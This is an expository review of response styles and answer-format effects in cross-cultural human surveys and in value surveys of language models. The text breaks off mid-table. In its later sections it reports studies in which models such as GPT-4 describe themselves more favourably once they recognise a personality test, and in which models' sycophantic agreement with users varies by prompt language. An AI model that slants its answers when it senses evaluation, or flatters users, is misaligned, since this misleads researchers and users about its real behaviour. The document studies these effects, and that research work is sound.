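# Cross-cultural response styles and answer-format effects in language model value surveys

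## What a value survey of a language model measures, and what a response style is

In a value survey of a language model, researchers give the model a questionnaire that social scientists wrote for people and treat its answers as evidence of the values it expresses. Many researchers repeat the questionnaire in several languages and compare the results, assuming that different answers mean different values. Survey researchers who study people have doubted that assumption for decades.

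The International Social Survey Programme, an annual survey in many countries, includes the item "All in all, family life suffers when the woman has a full-time job". Respondents choose one of five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A model might choose "disagree" when prompted in English and "agree" when prompted in Polish. This could be a difference in values, if the Polish prompt drew out a more traditional view of the family. But the model may also agree more readily with any statement in Polish. That would be a response style, a habit of using an answer scale in a particular way regardless of the question's content.

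The options could also produce the gap. The model may favour the first option in the list, and do so more strongly in one language than in the other. Or the Polish label for "agree" may be milder than the English one, so that the same opinion corresponds to a different option. Both would be format effects, which are changes in answers caused by the order, labels or numbering of the options while the question stays the same. Finally, the scoring program may have misread the Polish output. A single item cannot separate these explanations, because each could produce the same pair of recorded answers.

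### The questionnaires

The World Values Survey has run since 1981 and covers almost 120 societies. In each, interviewers ask a representative national sample standardized questions about religion, work, family, politics, national identity and tolerance of minorities. Its European counterpart, the European Values Study, also began in 1981 and repeats its interviews every nine years, according to its *About EVS*. The two projects' joint dataset for 2017 to 2022 contains answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. Researchers who want to know which country a model resembles usually compare its answers with data like this.

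The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures values less directly. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz based it on a theory of ten basic values, among them tradition, security, achievement and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature). Each item is a short portrait of a person, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and respondents say how much that person is like them. Every answer option has a label, and there are more options on the "like me" side than on the "not like me" side. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, attributes this imbalance to pretests in which people used the "like me" side more often. The European Social Survey, which covers about 30 countries every two years, has included a short version of the questionnaire since its first round.

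Many of the other items in value surveys use a Likert scale, a set of graded options that usually runs from strong agreement to strong disagreement. How a statement is keyed determines what agreement means. If researchers want to measure approval of women's employment, "Mothers should be free to work full-time" is forward-keyed because agreeing indicates more approval, while the statement about family life suffering is reverse-keyed because agreeing indicates less. Before averaging, researchers flip the reverse-keyed answers, so that on a five-point scale 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2.

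The Portrait Values Questionnaire has hardly any such counterweight. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) prints all 20 items of the version that the European Social Survey adopted for its 2025–26 round, and every item begins with "It is important to this person". A respondent who tends to answer "like me" therefore scores higher on all the values, including those that the theory treats as opposites.

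### How researchers interview a model

A researcher writes a prompt containing the survey question, its answer options and an instruction on how to reply. The prompt language is the language of the question and options. Some researchers add a country cue, a phrase naming the country whose people's answers the model should imitate or predict. The model then produces a number, a letter or a passage of text, and answer extraction converts this output into one of the survey's options.

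Researchers rarely give a model the survey questions in their original form. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) left out World Values Survey questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably refuse to answer, and reworded others, changing "your life" to "human life". That left 143 prompts in English, German and Czech. Native speakers corrected machine translations against the official survey versions, and each model received the whole questionnaire in one conversation.

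Libovický also tested the models in two conditions, one where they gave only a score and one where they wrote out their reasoning first. The models generated their answers either by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text, or by sampling, which picks the next piece at random according to the probabilities. Under sampling, Libovický treated each repeated conversation as the counterpart of one human respondent.

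These choices changed the result a great deal. Libovický put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and took the mean squared difference between model and population averages. Among the six countries studied, the difference between two human populations ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). When a small model from the French company Mistral reasoned before answering, its difference from the American average was 0.022 under sampling and 0.188 under greedy decoding. The same model therefore looked either about as close to the United States as some other Western countries are, or much further from it than Germany is from Iran. The four models tested were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to these choices. Even so, comparing two languages requires keeping all these settings fixed.

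### Three response styles and how to count them

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Extreme responding is the tendency to choose the end points of a scale, and midpoint responding is the tendency to choose its middle, also regardless of content. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different Styles, Different Times*, describe all three as traits of the respondent that shape an answer alongside the attitude the item is supposed to measure.

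Acquiescence raises average scores when items are forward-keyed. Midpoint responding pulls averages towards the middle and narrows the spread of scores, while extreme responding widens it. Response styles can also create correlations between largely unrelated attitudes. In *Response Styles in Survey Research*, Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe an analysis by Baumgartner and Steenkamp in which consumers' concern for their health correlated at 0.28 with ethnocentrism. The correlation fell to 0.02 after a correction for response styles.

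The usual way to measure a style is to count. For acquiescence, Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, subtract disagreements from agreements, separately for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and average the two results:

acquiescence = ½ × [(agreements − disagreements) ÷ items, forward-keyed + (agreements − disagreements) ÷ items, reverse-keyed]

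The index runs from −1, for someone who disagrees with everything, to 1, for someone who agrees with everything. The index of extreme responding is the share of answers at either end of the scale. Van Dijk and colleagues likewise average this index over the two kinds of item. The index of midpoint responding is the share of answers in the middle.

Here is an invented respondent who has answered ten statements about women's employment, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".

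| Statements | Answers | Agree (4 or 5) | Disagree (1 or 2) | Middle (3) | End points (1 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five forward-keyed | 5, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Five reverse-keyed | 4, 2, 5, 4, 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Net agreement is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 on the forward-keyed statements and (3 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.4 on the reverse-keyed ones, so acquiescence is 0.6. Three of the ten answers are at an end point, so extreme responding is 0.3, and two are in the middle, so midpoint responding is 0.2. Some researchers count agreements without subtracting disagreements, which gives an acquiescence of 0.7 for the same answers. Figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

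The respondent averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed statements alone, which looks like firm approval of women's employment. The average across all ten statements, with the reverse-keyed answers flipped, is 3.3, barely above neutral. Most of the apparent approval came from the respondent's habit of agreeing with nearly everything. Researchers can separate the attitude from this bias by writing each answer as the sum of the two.

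Not every scale allows all three counts. According to a data quality guide from GESIS, the German social science institute, the midpoint index applies only to scales with a numeric midpoint, and the acquiescence index only to scales that run from agreement to disagreement. The ten-point scales common in the World Values Survey and the six-point scale that the European Social Survey uses for the portraits have no middle option.

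### Why one topic is not enough

A convinced supporter of women's employment might answer 5, 5, 4, 5, 4 to the forward-keyed statements and 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 to the reverse-keyed ones. These answers are consistent and show no sign of a habit of agreeing. But a researcher who had only the forward-keyed statements would compute an acquiescence of 1.0, higher than the 0.8 of the respondent who does tend to agree. Over the full set, the supporter's score is correctly 0, the average of 1.0 and −1.0.

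Opinions can still distort the other two indices when the statements are balanced. Six of the supporter's ten answers are at an end point, so the index of extreme responding is 0.6, but the reason is a strong opinion on this one subject. Similarly, a person with no view on women's employment would seem to have a habit of midpoint responding. Researchers can address this by counting over statements on many unrelated topics, since nobody is likely to hold strong views, or no views, on all of them. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas therefore note that counting works only with heterogeneous items.

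In surveys of people, measured response styles vary with the topic. Van Dijk and colleagues computed their indices for the same 16 countries on five topics. Average acquiescence was 0.20 for statements about social inequality and 0.07 for statements about the role of government. A pure habit would not depend on the topic in this way. The researchers suggest that styles are stronger on topics that matter to people personally, but their figures fit this only loosely. The 41 Dutch raters who judged personal relevance ranked national identity lowest of the four topics they saw, yet its acquiescence score was 0.19. Some of the variation between topics is probably opinion that the index failed to remove.

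According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas's summary, De Beuckelaer, Weijters and Rutten measured response styles both from the items of the questionnaire itself and from a separate set of varied items. The two acquiescence scores correlated weakly at best, even though the overall level of agreement was the same. For extreme responding, the correlation was moderate to strong.

Agreeing with both an item and its reverse-keyed counterpart is not always acquiescence. The two statements are seldom exact opposites, and a person may sensibly agree both that mothers should be free to work and that family life suffers when they do. Negated wording can also confuse people.

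In a balanced questionnaire, a strong response habit can produce a moderate score. A model that answers 4 to all ten statements above has an acquiescence of 1.0, but its attitude score is 3.0, the neutral point. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about personality tests, where instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) have repeated one option across items of both kinds. Human averages on a standard test lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, so such a model's scores can resemble a person's.

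### Measurement equivalence

Comparing two groups requires measurement equivalence, the condition that a score means the same in each group or language. Survey statisticians, who also speak of measurement invariance, usually test it with a simple model of how an answer arises:

answer = intercept + loading × value + noise

The value is what the researcher wants to know but cannot observe. The loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected answer when the value is zero. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, distinguish three levels of comparability. At the lowest, the same items measure the same value in every group. If the loadings are also equal across groups, researchers can compare how values relate to other things, such as whether universalism is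 equally related to support for immigration in two countries. They can compare averages only if the intercepts are equal too.

Response styles can violate these conditions. If Polish prompts add half a point to every answer a model gives, they raise the Polish intercepts and the Polish average without any difference in values. Extreme responding moves answers away from the middle of the scale, which changes the loadings, so comparisons of relationships between variables may also be misleading.

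Human surveys often fail the test. Zercher and colleagues examined three universalism items from the European Social Survey across 15 countries and six rounds, which gave 90 groups and 173,071 respondents. The averages of only 37 groups were comparable under the strict test, compared with 73 under a looser test that tolerates small differences in loadings and intercepts. The review *How to Obtain Comparable Measures for Cross-National Comparisons* reports that many scales of national identity, religiosity and attitudes to democracy also did not fully reach equivalence.

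Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that failing the test does not matter for comparing values across cultures, partly because a value index may be just a sum defined by its items rather than an estimate of a hidden quantity. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. The dispute matters less for language models than it might seem to, because a habit of agreeing would raise a simple sum of forward-keyed items just as it would raise an estimate of a hidden value.

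Sühr and colleagues argue that a human questionnaire always produces a score for a model, but that the score lacks its human meaning until someone shows that the items relate to one another in the model as they do in people. Libovický made a similar check by comparing the correlations between answers. The distance between the correlation patterns of two human populations was at most 0.95, while the models' patterns were between 1.17 and 2.13 from the American one. The Mistral model whose average answers came within 0.022 of the American averages still had a correlation pattern 1.62 from the American one.

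There are three main views of why a model's answers differ between languages. The first is that models learn human response styles along with each language, so a model answering in Polish uses the scale somewhat as Polish respondents do. The second is that the styles come from the model and the questionnaire, and have little to do with the habits of any human population. The third is that models also express different values in different languages, so part of the gap would remain after a perfect correction for style and format.

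## How people's use of answer scales differs by country and by language

To test whether models copy human response styles, researchers need to know how people in each country and language use answer scales. Psychologists and marketing researchers have found sizeable differences between countries, although how the countries rank depends on the kind of scale. When similar people answer in different languages, the differences are smaller and less consistent.

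### Differences between countries

Much of the early evidence comes from marketing. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, measured five response styles in large, representative samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries. The five were acquiescence, extreme responding, midpoint responding, disacquiescence (the tendency to disagree regardless of content) and noncontingent responding (answering carelessly or at random). Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen (2004), in *Response Styles In Rating Scales*, compared marketing surveys from six European countries and found more acquiescence and extreme responding in Mediterranean countries than in north-western ones.

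The management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing found a similar divide across 26 countries in *Response Styles in Cross-national Mail Survey Research* (2006). According to her later summary, *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2022), respondents in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than those in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Russians and Poles disagreed often and seldom chose the middle, while Bulgarians and Lithuanians did the reverse. Respondents in China and Hong Kong often chose the middle and rarely the end points, while those in Malaysia and India showed the opposite pattern on nearly every index. Of the 26 countries, Japan had the least agreement, the most disagreement and the most middle answers.

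Harzing also found that acquiescence and extreme responding were both more common in countries with high scores for extraversion and for three cultural dimensions: collectivism (putting the group before the individual), power distance (accepting unequal power) and uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity). Of these characteristics, only collectivism has been linked to acquiescence repeatedly. In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016) review earlier work by Johnson and colleagues, who also linked acquiescence to collectivism, but to low rather than high power distance and uncertainty avoidance. Johnson's team had acquiescence data from only ten countries, which may explain the conflict.

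National differences in acquiescence are fairly stable across surveys. In 2004, Peter Smith calculated national levels from seven large surveys, and most correlations between the surveys' country scores were between 0.5 and 0.7, even though the surveys had different questions and samples. However, none of the surveys included reverse-keyed items, so shared opinions may account for some of the agreement.

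Smith and colleagues used items better suited to measuring response styles. They surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, recruited through social networks and community organisations. Participants rated 19 statements, ten forward-keyed and nine reverse-keyed, on a six-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". They also rated how much the person described in each of 21 Schwartz portraits was like them. The researchers measured acquiescence by the average answer, without reverse-scoring any items, and extreme responding by the number of answers at either end of the scale. Differences between groups accounted for about a quarter of the variation in each index, and differences between individuals accounted for the rest.

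Groups that often chose end points for the statements also tended to do so for the portraits, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 55 groups. For acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, the correlation between the two formats was only 0.11. The Baganda group in Uganda, for example, averaged 3.92 on the statements, well above the overall mean of 3.63, but 3.71 on the portraits, well below the mean of 4.08. The Thai group was below the mean on the statements, at 3.51, and above it on the portraits, at 4.40.

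The kinds of culture that acquiesced also differed between the statements and the portraits. Groups whose members emphasised harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence agreed more with the statements. Groups that valued self-reliance and a consistent self answered "like me" more often on the portraits. The statements and portraits differ in subject as well, so the answer format may not be the whole explanation. Smith and colleagues reply that a difference in subject should also have affected extreme responding, and it did not.

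Other researchers have also found that differences in response style depend on the question format. Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, showed that differences between nations were not stable when the format changed. Si and Cullen (1998), in *Response Categories and Potential Cultural Bias*, removed the explicit midpoint from a management questionnaire, and their East Asian respondents' answers became less central and more varied. Researchers therefore cannot assume that Japanese respondents answer portraits, or a ten-point scale without a midpoint, in the same way as a five-point agreement scale.

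### Changing the language of the questionnaire

Comparing countries cannot isolate the effect of language on how people use answer scales, because the people, their schooling and their opinions also differ. To separate language from these other differences, researchers have given bilingual people a questionnaire in one language or the other.

The largest such study is Harzing (2005), *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* The participants were 3,419 university students in 24 countries. In each country, half were assigned to answer in English and half in their native language. The 68 items covered cultural values, the ideal job and reasons for choosing a course.

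For each item and each language version, Harzing computed an F-value, which compares the spread of the country averages with the spread of individual answers within countries. An F-value near 1 means the countries do not differ. On 64 of the 68 items, the countries differed less in English, and the reduction was significant for 58 of them. For the statement "People should work hard and sacrifice enjoyment to accomplish important things", the F-value was 19.1 in the native languages and 3.4 in English. Over the 42 items on cultural values, the average F-value was 10.4 in the native languages and 5.9 in English.

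In the 26-country study, Harzing found that people gave more middle answers and fewer extreme ones when the questionnaire was in English than when it was in their native language. Students with better English also chose extreme answers more often and middle answers less often.

In *Answering tendencies on questionnaires*, Chee, Lee and colleagues (2024) had the same 111 Malaysian participants complete five questionnaires in English and in their first language, about a week apart. The first language was Mandarin for 64 participants and Malay for 47, and half of the participants started in English. The researchers chose topics with no obvious cultural content, such as working memory, stress and ways of coping with problems.

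Of 18 comparisons of response style, five passed a strict significance threshold:

| First language | Questionnaire | Index (median) | In first language | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | Coping | Items agreed with | 82% | 75% |
| Mandarin | Quality of life | Items agreed with | 41% | 48% |
| Mandarin | Quality of life | End-point answers out of 23 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Malay | Coping | Items agreed with | 86% | 82% |
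| Malay | Coping | End-point answers out of 28 | 9 | 13 |

Mandarin speakers agreed more in Mandarin on one questionnaire and more in English on another. The Malay speakers chose end points more often in English than in their native language, which also contradicts Harzing's result. Chee and colleagues cite a study by Messner that found the same for bilingual speakers of English and Kannada, a language of southern India.

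The agreement figures need some caution because neither questionnaire has an agree–disagree scale. An answer counted as "agreeing" if it reported using a coping strategy at least a little, or having a quality-of-life problem at least sometimes. The counts therefore cannot separate a habit of agreeing from a change in what people reported about themselves.

### Cultural accommodation, weak command and translation

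One explanation for these language effects is cultural accommodation, in which people shift their answers towards the culture they associate with the language they are answering in. They may also have absorbed some of its speakers' attitudes while learning it. A Chinese–English bilingual, for example, might give more individualistic answers in English than in Chinese. Some researchers have proposed an opposite process, ethnic affirmation, in which people assert their own culture more strongly when they answer in a foreign language, but it has less support.

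Harzing (2004), in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, tested accommodation with students from 14 countries and a British comparison group. Harzing standardised each student's answers within each set of questions. This removes a general tendency to give high, low or widely spread ratings, so a simple habit of agreeing or of choosing end points cannot explain the results. The analysis covered only the 106 cases where the native-language average differed from the British one. In 46 of these, the English and native-language averages also differed, and in 42 of those 46 the English answers had moved towards the British ones.

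The rival explanation is weak command of the second language. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) suggests that respondents "sit on the fence" in a foreign language because they lack the confidence to answer decisively. This fits the finding that students with better English gave more extreme answers. It also fits a 2012 study by Harzing and three colleagues, who asked Chinese, Australian and German respondents whether various workplace behaviours were more typically Australian or Chinese. According to Harzing's summary, people who had learned more about national differences gave more extreme answers, probably because they were surer of them.

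Weak command of a language can also produce acquiescence. In *Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence*, Hu, Suitner and Navarrete (2024) randomly assigned 413 native Italian speakers to judge 100 personality traits in either Italian or English, choosing "It's me" or "It's not me" for each. Half of the traits were opposite in meaning to the other half, such as "extroverted" and "introverted".

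In the first of three experiments, language did not significantly affect participants' choices. In the other two, the researchers left out English words that participants did not know, and participants accepted more traits in English than in Italian. The odds of answering "It's me" were about 15 per cent lower in Italian. Rejecting a trait took longer than accepting it, and the difference was larger in English. Hu and colleagues explain this with a theory that people provisionally accept a statement as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes further effort, which is harder in a foreign language. In the third experiment, participants with weaker English also accepted more traits.

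Weak command of a language could also explain the Malay speakers' answers. Although Malay was their first language, 55 per cent said they normally thought in English, whereas 58 per cent of the Mandarin speakers said they thought in Mandarin. Both groups gave more extreme answers in the language most of them thought in, though each on only one questionnaire. The explanation fits Messner's Kannada speakers less well, because their English proficiency was only weakly related to extreme responding.

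More frequent middle answers cannot by themselves explain why countries' answers converged in English. If every student moved halfway towards the middle of the scale, the spread between countries and the spread within them would shrink by the same proportion, so the F-values would not change.

Translation is another possible explanation. The students who answered in English all read the same text as the British comparison group, while the native-language groups read a different translation for each language. Small differences in the wording of the statements or answer labels would push the native-language averages apart and away from the British ones, the pattern Harzing attributed to accommodation. The translators had a second person translate their work back into English to check it, and Harzing argues that any remaining inaccuracies would have little effect over 68 items and 24 countries.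 But an F-value measures how far apart the countries are, and translation errors that differ between languages tend to increase that distance instead of cancelling out.

Later results also suggest that the rating scale is part of the cause. Harzing recounts in *Language effects in international mail surveys* (2022) that answering in English reduced the differences between countries less on seven-point scales than on five-point ones, and very little when business students ranked solutions to a management problem instead of rating statements. If English had changed the students' values, the rankings should have changed too. But the rankings covered different subjects, so they do not rule out accommodation on other questions. Weak command of English is the better-supported explanation for differences in middle and extreme answers. Some accommodation of values remains plausible, but the split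 design cannot distinguish it from the effects of translation.

### Error or a way of communicating

Researchers also disagree about what a response style is. Many treat it as an error to remove before comparing countries. Others think people in some cultures normally communicate by agreeing readily or avoiding strong statements, so correcting for it would discard real information about them.

The case for error is strongest where researchers can check the answers against other evidence. Van Herk and colleagues compared ratings with national consumer statistics and with respondents' reports of their own behavior, and found discrepancies that pointed to response styles. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries*, participants rated people described in short vignettes as well as themselves. If respondents in one country use the end points more often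 for the same fictional people, the likely reason is how they use the scale. The samples differed clearly in how often they gave extreme and neutral answers to the vignettes. Correcting the self-ratings for this changed the order of the countries on conscientiousness and how well that order predicted outside measures.

Smith, by contrast, has argued since 2004 that acquiescence reflects a style of communication. In a culture that values harmony, people may agree with a stranger's statement to be polite. Harmony-minded groups do agree more with statements, which supports this reading, but the same groups did not say "like me" more often to the portraits.

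He, Bartram and colleagues, in *Response Styles and Personality Traits*, looked for a link between response styles and national personality. Earlier attempts were usually circular because they measured personality with the same rating scales that response styles distort. To avoid this, He and colleagues used a forced-choice test, in which people compare several statements and pick those most and least like themselves. This format doesn't let people agree with everything, and it has no end points or midpoint to favour. They compared the personality scores of 113,480 working adults in 39 countries with response styles from six waves of the International Social Survey Programme.

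Countries with more extreme responding scored higher on being persuasive, controlling and outspoken, and lower on being democratic, adaptable and emotionally controlled. Midpoint responding had the opposite pattern. He et al. conclude that the two styles are opposite ends of one cultural tendency to amplify or moderate what one says, which they compare to a volume button.

Their evidence for acquiescence is much weaker. Acquiescence did not belong to this common tendency and was not significantly related to any of the 32 personality traits. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other personality questionnaires, the links between response styles and the five broadest traits mostly did not match. With 32 traits and several indices, some of the significant correlations may be due to chance. None of the personality samples represented a national population.

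When people habitually agree out of courtesy, a researcher can mistake their "agree" for an opinion about women's employment. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend estimating response styles in every cross-cultural study and deciding whether to subtract them based on what the study measures. If it measures something closely related to the style, such as how much people value harmony, subtracting the style may remove part of the real difference between cultures. The World Values Survey makes no such adjustment, so its results implicitly include acquiescence as part of the values. When comparing average opinions, it is safer to treat acquiescence as error. Extreme responding is more plausibly a form of communication, but it can also distort the averages.

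### What a model would do if it copied people

Country results do not directly predict how a model should answer in a given prompt language, because groups that share a language can use answer scales very differently. Ten of Smith and colleagues' 55 groups answered in English alone. Their average number of end-point answers to 19 statements ranged from 2.9 (Singapore) to 8.5 (the Damara of Namibia), which is most of the range across all 55 groups. The two British groups averaged about 4. Among Spanish speakers, the average was 1.7 in urban Peru and 7.2 among the Mapuche of Chile. Two groups in Russia, both answering in Russian, averaged 3.8 and 6.1. A Spanish prompt without a country cue therefore does not determine which Spanish-speaking population the model should resemble.

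In the bilingual studies, English was usually the participants' second language, whereas many models are trained on more English than any other language. If weak command of a language leads models to give more middle answers, as it seems to with people, the extra middle answers should appear in the languages a model handles least well.

The evidence on some countries' response styles is also mixed. Harzing found high acquiescence in most of Latin America, but on Smith and colleagues' nearly balanced set of statements, all three Brazilian groups agreed less than either German group. A model that agreed more readily in Polish than in English would not be reproducing the response style of Polish people, who disagreed unusually often in Harzing's data.

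The predictions below are for agree–disagree scales. Except where the table says otherwise, they are relative to the average across countries.

| Prompt language | What copying people would produce | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Many middle answers, few end points, little agreement | Good. Harzing found the middle answers, Smith and colleagues the scarcity of end points, and both found low agreement. |
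| Chinese | Many middle answers, few end points | Good for countries, weak for the language itself: Chee and colleagues found more end points in Mandarin than in English on one questionnaire. |
| Latin American Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese | More end points than in German or Swedish; perhaps more agreement | Fair for end points, with urban Peru as an exception. Mixed for agreement. |
| Arabic | Many end points | Few studies, mainly Smith and colleagues' four groups in Egypt, Lebanon and Oman. |
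| Polish, Russian | Frequent disagreement, few middle answers | Few studies, mainly Harzing. |
| Malay | More agreement and fewer end points than in English | Few studies: one questionnaire with 47 people and one national sample. Harzing's results for Malaysia point the other way on end points. |
| Any language the model knows poorly | More middle answers, or more agreement if there is no middle option | Fair in people, from Harzing and Hu and colleagues, with Messner's Kannada speakers as a partial exception. |

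## The view that models take over human response styles with each language

A language model learns each language from text by its speakers. If Japanese writers tend to hedge and Arabic writers tend to intensify, the model may learn those habits along with the grammar, and they may affect how it answers a questionnaire. Researchers could then correct for them using what psychologists already know about response styles in each country.

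### How a response style could reach a model

A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, so phrases common in a language become probable in its output in that language. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of turning down a request. Western text may more often favour a direct "no", and East Asian text a polite promise to consider it. A model asked which reply it prefers may therefore choose differently in English and Chinese.

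That example concerns an opinion about manners. A model that had learned a response style, such as softening every opinion in Chinese, would choose "agree" over "strongly agree" on religion, work and politics alike. A model could also learn to use rating scales directly from training text, which probably includes product reviews with star ratings.

In a later stage, developers train the model on people's ratings of its replies. This tends to reward agreeable replies, which could make the model more likely to answer "agree". Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, suggest that developers' measures against excessive agreement work better in English and other languages with plentiful data. If so, models would agree more in the remaining languages, whatever the response habits of their speakers.

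The mechanism has some weak points. Aldahlawi and colleagues cite figures that put English at about 93 per cent of GPT-3's training data and nearly 90 per cent of Llama 2's, though both models are old and newer ones may have a more even mix of languages. They also cite evidence that models may partly translate other languages into English internally, which could bring English speakers' response styles into every language. Groups that share a language can also differ in how they use answer scales, as Spanish speakers in Peru and Chile do, and a model that learned from several groups might resemble none of them.

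The view holds that models show human-like response biases and that these biases vary between languages as they do between people. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, because a model could have the same mild acquiescence in every language.

### Human-like biases in older and newer models

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five, a common set of five broad personality traits. They asked the questions in batches of one to 20, with a new conversation for each batch. With larger batches, GPT-4 described itself more favourably. Its score for conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale, and its score for neuroticism (proneness to negative emotion) fell from 2.87 to 2.02. GPT-4's scores shifted by an average of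 1.20 human standard deviations, and Llama 3's by 0.98. One standard deviation is a typical difference between a person and the average.

GPT-4 identified sets of five questions as coming from a personality test with over 90 per cent accuracy. When the researchers told it this was a personality test, its answers shifted even when it received only one question at a time.

Socially desirable responding of this kind resembles what people do, but it depends on each statement's content, so it is not a response style in the sense used here. A habit of agreeing explains at most part of it. Salecha and colleagues also reworded every statement so that agreeing meant less of the trait. Such a habit would have lowered the scores on the four traits that people approve of, but GPT-4's answers still shifted towards the desirable end, by 0.54 standard deviations.

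In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on five biases known from surveys of people. They took questions from American opinion polls and wrote a second version of each that should move people's answers in a known direction, for example by reversing the options or adding a middle one. They also made misspelt versions, which people tend to answer the same way as the originals. No model's answers moved in the human direction on all five biases, and misspellings significantly changed every model's answers.

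One of their results does support the idea that models pick up biases from text. Base models, which have not been trained on human ratings, were more sensitive to the changes in wording than the chat versions of the same models. The base version of the largest Llama 2 model came closest to the human pattern. Later training may therefore weaken these biases, although the comparison covers only three pairs of models.

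The test of acquiescence was weak. The second version of each question began with words such as "Wouldn't you agree that", and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that this negative phrasing itself influences people's answers.

Developers have since replaced all these models, but newer ones still produce favourable self-descriptions. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with 3.04. Its extraversion was close to the human average. These scores alone do not prove distortion, because developers may have trained the model to be careful and calm.

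Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models play 50 invented people with known personalities. They told each model to answer once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, the second instruction moved scores far towards the desirable end. The shift was much smaller when the models had to compare two equally desirable statements. The experiment shows that models can slant their answers when told to, but not how much they do so unprompted.

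The best recent evidence on response styles themselves is *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026). Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer a 68-item questionnaire about work, in Lithuanian, as each employee would. They then compared the models' answers with those of 263 employees. On an index that balances forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the models were only slightly more acquiescent than the people, by 0.24 human standard deviations on average. The models differed from the people much more in how they used the scale.

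The same researchers extended the comparison to 47 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026):

| | 263 employees | Median of 47 models | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-point answers | 27% | 3% | 0% |
| Middle answers | 21% | 38% | 45% |
| Acquiescence relative to the employees, in human standard deviations | 0 | +0.21 | +0.53 |

Compared with the employees, the median model agreed less with forward-keyed items and more with reverse-keyed ones. A habit of agreeing would have raised agreement with both. The models' answers mostly shifted towards the middle of the scale from both sides, and newer releases seemed to spread their answers even less than older ones. This difference between releases is tentative because it is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that training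 models as assistants may favour moderate answers.

The models chose end points about a tenth as often as the employees did. If they had learned how Lithuanians use rating scales, the two rates should have been similar. The employees were not a representative sample, and they answered during the first coronavirus lockdown, when opinions about change at work may have been unusually strong, but neither fact seems likely to explain so large a gap. These figures cover only one survey language, so they are not evidence of whether the models would use even fewer end points in Japanese, or more in Arabic.

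### Agreement by prompt language

Aldahlawi and colleagues compared the replies of three small commercial models across six languages. They put 353 opinions from Twitter about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism into the form "One of my friends thinks that …" and followed each with a question about the model's own stance. GPT-4o translated the prompts from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and classified the replies as agreement, disagreement or neutrality. Two people checked 50 of the English and 50 of the Arabic classifications and found no errors.

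Each cell gives the percentages of replies that agreed, disagreed and were neutral, calculated from the study's counts.

| Prompt language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21 / 27 / 52 | 45 / 0 / 55 | 36 / 55 / 9 |
| Chinese | 8 / 7 / 85 | 18 / 4 / 78 | 43 / 13 / 44 |
| English | 3 / 4 / 93 | 18 / 11 / 71 | 11 / 62 / 27 |
| French | 12 / 9 / 79 | 18 / 19 / 64 | 43 / 9 / 47 |
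| Portuguese | 6 / 14 / 80 | 10 / 0 / 89 | 2 / 45 / 53 |
| Spanish | 4 / 33 / 63 | 25 / 0 / 75 | 35 / 40 / 25 |

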